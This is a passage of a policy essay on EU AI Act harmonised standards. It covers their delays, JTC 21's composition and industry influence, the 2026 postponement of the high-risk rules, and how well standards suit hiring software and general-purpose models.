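A standard could be very useful here, if it uses the right metric. If 100 out of 10,000 welds are faulty, a program that accepts every weld is right 99% of the time but finds none of the faults. The standard should specify what share of faulty welds the software must find and how many good ones it may reject. Experts can reliably check the software's results by cutting the welds open.

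The required share should depend on what the factory makes. A missed crack in a shelf bracket is usually a nuisance, but one in a pressure vessel could kill someone. The label "anomaly detection" applies to both cases, so a careful criticality check would have to cover the product as well as the software.

Under the AI Act, the weld inspection software will usually fall into the lowest class, because Annex III doesn't list it and it is not normally a safety component of a regulated product. Safety law for the pressure vessel still applies. As with other factory software, using the results to evaluate individual workers could make it high-risk.

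Now suppose that the factory uses AI to rank job applicants. This system helps decide who gets access to something scarce, so it would fail the criticality check's test for harmlessness. The closest general example in the pyramid is automatic credit allocation, at level 3. By analogy, the ranking software would need approval before use, as well as disclosure and later checks. The AI Act classes it as high-risk but lets its provider carry out the conformity assessment.

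A standard is harder to write for hiring software, because no physical test can confirm whether an applicant was the right choice, and the company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. If developers train the software on past hiring decisions, it may score highly for accuracy by repeating the prejudices behind them.

Testers could still compare how often the software recommends equally qualified men and women. But someone has to decide which qualifications count and how large a difference is acceptable, which are partly legal and political questions. Under the AI Act, the provider of the ranking software will answer them first, subject to later checks by the authorities. The roadmap's certification programme would allow an independent tester to examine the provider's answers before any employer used the software.

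## Has relying on standards worked for the AI Act?

Relying on standards has mostly not worked so far. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, but by early December 2026 companies could use only one officially recognised standard. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Legislators still kept the method and gave the committees more time.

### One recognised standard

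The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. It asked for standards on risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 missed the first deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August 2025, which JTC 21 also missed.

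Only one standard, EN 18286, has been recognised so far. It covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI need. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published a reference to the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other nine areas still lack a recognised standard.

JTC 21 has published much more than this. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. But the published ones include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, neither of which gives a presumption of conformity. Most of the 11 documents available by June 2025 came from the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). JTC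 21 has also approved documents on data governance and on bias, but the article *Standardised bias?* notes that these aren't standards.

Other important drafts are at the enquiry stage, when national bodies and the public can comment. The draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached this stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in its CEN catalogue entry. DIN (2026) held the German enquiry on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November.

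EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to recognition. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around September 2027. Companies would then have less than three months to change how they develop products before the first high-risk rules apply.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

Some of the delay has little to do with technology. JTC 21 started work while Parliament and Council were still changing the law. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

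The technical reasons are probably harder to fix. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard needs a test that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. But many AI systems are probabilistic, so the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

Suppose recruitment software built on a language model ranks 200 applicants, and the employer invites the top 20. An applicant might come 18th in one run and 23rd in the next. A laboratory can often prevent this by fixing random settings and software versions, but then it may be testing a configuration that no employer uses.

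Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. The laboratory would first measure a baseline under fixed conditions, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results change. For the recruitment software, a standard could limit how far applicants move between runs.

Data causes a second problem. A model's behaviour depends on the data used to train and test it, but providers often get this data from others, with incomplete documentation. A standard that ignored data would miss a major source of errors, but requiring full control over all of it would block legitimate products. Bisconti and Galisai suggest asking for more evidence where the system could do more harm.

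Evaluation methods are also immature. Models can score well on many benchmarks through superficial pattern matching, and their performance can drop sharply when the data changes slightly. Bias depends so much on context that a single score can't capture it. Providers keep updating their models after sale, so a standard has to specify which changes require a new assessment.

Finally, AI is usually one component of a larger system, and the acceptable error rate depends on that system. A tool that supports medical diagnosis must miss far fewer cases than one that moderates online content. Bisconti and Galisai conclude that general standards should define methods and documentation, while sector standards should set the thresholds. Wahlster's minimum scores for machine translation would belong in a sector standard.

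The EU wants standards of this second kind too. The 2026 amendment calls for the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. But these combined standards are supposed to build on the recognised general standards, most of which don't exist yet.

Bisconti and Galisai still see a need for standards. Without them, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

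### Too late, too detailed and too European?

In *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (May 2025), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticized the draft standards on different grounds. It complained that they were coming too slowly and risked becoming unusable. It thought that many were too detailed and that "homegrown European standards" would make it harder for companies to sell the same product internationally.

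Bitkom asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules by at least 24 months, cut the number of standards projects, and build on international standards wherever possible. It pointed out that 1.25 million sites worldwide already had certificates under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A company with such a certificate would rather extend its existing system than run a second one for AI.

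Bitkom's argument fits Wahlster's hope that standards would help German AI become an export success. But international standards don't always cover what the law requires. Bitkom wanted AI quality management to build on ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission rejected this, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's commercial goals, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A firm could manage risks to its commercial goals well and still use AI that unfairly rejects qualified job applicants.

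Bitkom's members would pay for compliance, so they have an interest in lighter standards. But Bisconti and Galisai also recommend reusing international text where it fits and writing European requirements only where the law requires more. That seems a better rule than preferring either kind of standard in general.

### How missing standards postponed the law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates after which the rules would apply anyway. Companies would have had time to use the standards, but the pace of a private committee would have influenced when a law took effect.

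Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

The Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. Both delays are shorter than Bitkom wanted.

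The European Parliament and Council name JTC 21's late standards as only one reason for the delay in the text of the amendment. They also blame member states that were slow to set up authorities and systems for conformity assessment, and the lack of common specifications and other guidance. The Commission could have written common specifications itself, but it had told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

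The roadmap's experts were right to worry in 2022 that the standards might not be ready in time. But they wanted common specifications only as a last resort, and when the standards came late, the EU had none ready.

The delay also harms the people the rules are meant to protect. If a provider lawfully sells a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The longer the delay, the more systems can qualify for this exception.

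The postponement didn't pause the whole Act, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

### Should standards committees decide questions of rights?

Even if the standards arrived on time, they would face an objection about who writes them. Harmonised standards traditionally dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, but those for the AI Act must also help protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. "But how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" asked Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

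A standards committee might avoid deciding how much bias is acceptable in recruitment software by prescribing only a procedure. A provider could then follow every step and still sell a discriminatory system. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, raised this problem with Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

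The group searched online for people who said they were involved in JTC 21 and found 143. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 came from civil society. Experts told the group that multinationals could place staff in several national delegations, and that consultants did not have to reveal who was paying them.

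But the Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two counts are hard to compare. Corporate Europe Observatory could find only people who advertised their role, while the questionnaire's results depend on who replied, and some "independents" may be consultants. Outsiders can't settle the matter because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations.

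Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. But a volunteer from a charity may have to follow as many drafts as a multinational's full-time standards team.

CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment through the national standards bodies on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also say they have done more than usual to inform the public, for example through a JTC 21 website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

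Their attempt to speed up the work weakens this defence somewhat. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry had a positive result. JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A civil rights group could therefore report a serious fault during the enquiry and still see the first version published unchanged. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and promised that the enquiry would remain open.

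On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and said she considered its review of finished standards meaningful. But in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she also encouraged the Commission to push standards bodies towards more transparent procedures.

Some academics want to go further and recommend a "twin track", in which the Commission also writes common specifications through a more open process, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would suit questions such as what discrimination is acceptable better than it would suit log formats. It would help with the delays only if the Commission could find enough technical experts of its own.

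### A voluntary German standard

Germany has meanwhile tried voluntary certification. In November 2025 MISSION KI, a federally funded AI initiative, presented a quality standard for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

This avoids some of JTC 21's difficulties. Nobody has to match the standard to each legal requirement for high-risk systems, and a provider that finds it too expensive can ignore it. Certification is voluntary, which also fits Wahlster's view that harmless chatbots shouldn't need certificates.

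The same freedom limits what the standard can achieve. Providers with weak products have the least reason to have them tested, and the value of a certificate will depend on whether customers ask for it. A hospital buying scheduling software might ask for one, but someone choosing a free recipe app probably won't.

### Do standards suit general-purpose AI?

DIN and DKE published the second edition of the roadmap in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Six months later, the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems only. By October 2026 it hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

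For now, the AI Act relies on a Code of Practice for these models. Providers can use it to show that they meet their obligations, and the Commission describes it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But following the code doesn't give providers a presumption of conformity.

The code is also quite different from a typical product standard. Commitment 8, for example, concerns how companies manage systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must:

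- assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking these risks
- give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power
- promote a healthy risk culture.

Under the checklist that the Commission uses to review harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 shows that exceptions are possible where the law itself requires a management system, but much of the code would fit badly into the usual format.

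Testing the models themselves is even harder. Unlike weld inspection software, a language model may write a poem for one user and operate another company's software for the next. Bisconti and Galisai note that harmful behaviour can emerge from a model's interaction with prompts and tools, which requires families of tests and attempts to provoke failures. A fixed list of tests would soon become outdated, because developers release new models every few months, while the first AI Act standard took more than three years from request to recognition.

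Standards could still help with narrower tasks, such as specifying the format of technical documentation, how to report test results, or which logs investigators need after an incident. Thresholds would make more sense for products built on a model, such as recruitment software.

The debate about the most capable models has partly moved beyond product rules. In September 2026, Germany's digital minister called for an international AI authority. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and that Brussels was considering a global agreement on AI. Standards bodies could supply test methods for such an agreement, but governments would have to decide who may inspect a model or stop its release.
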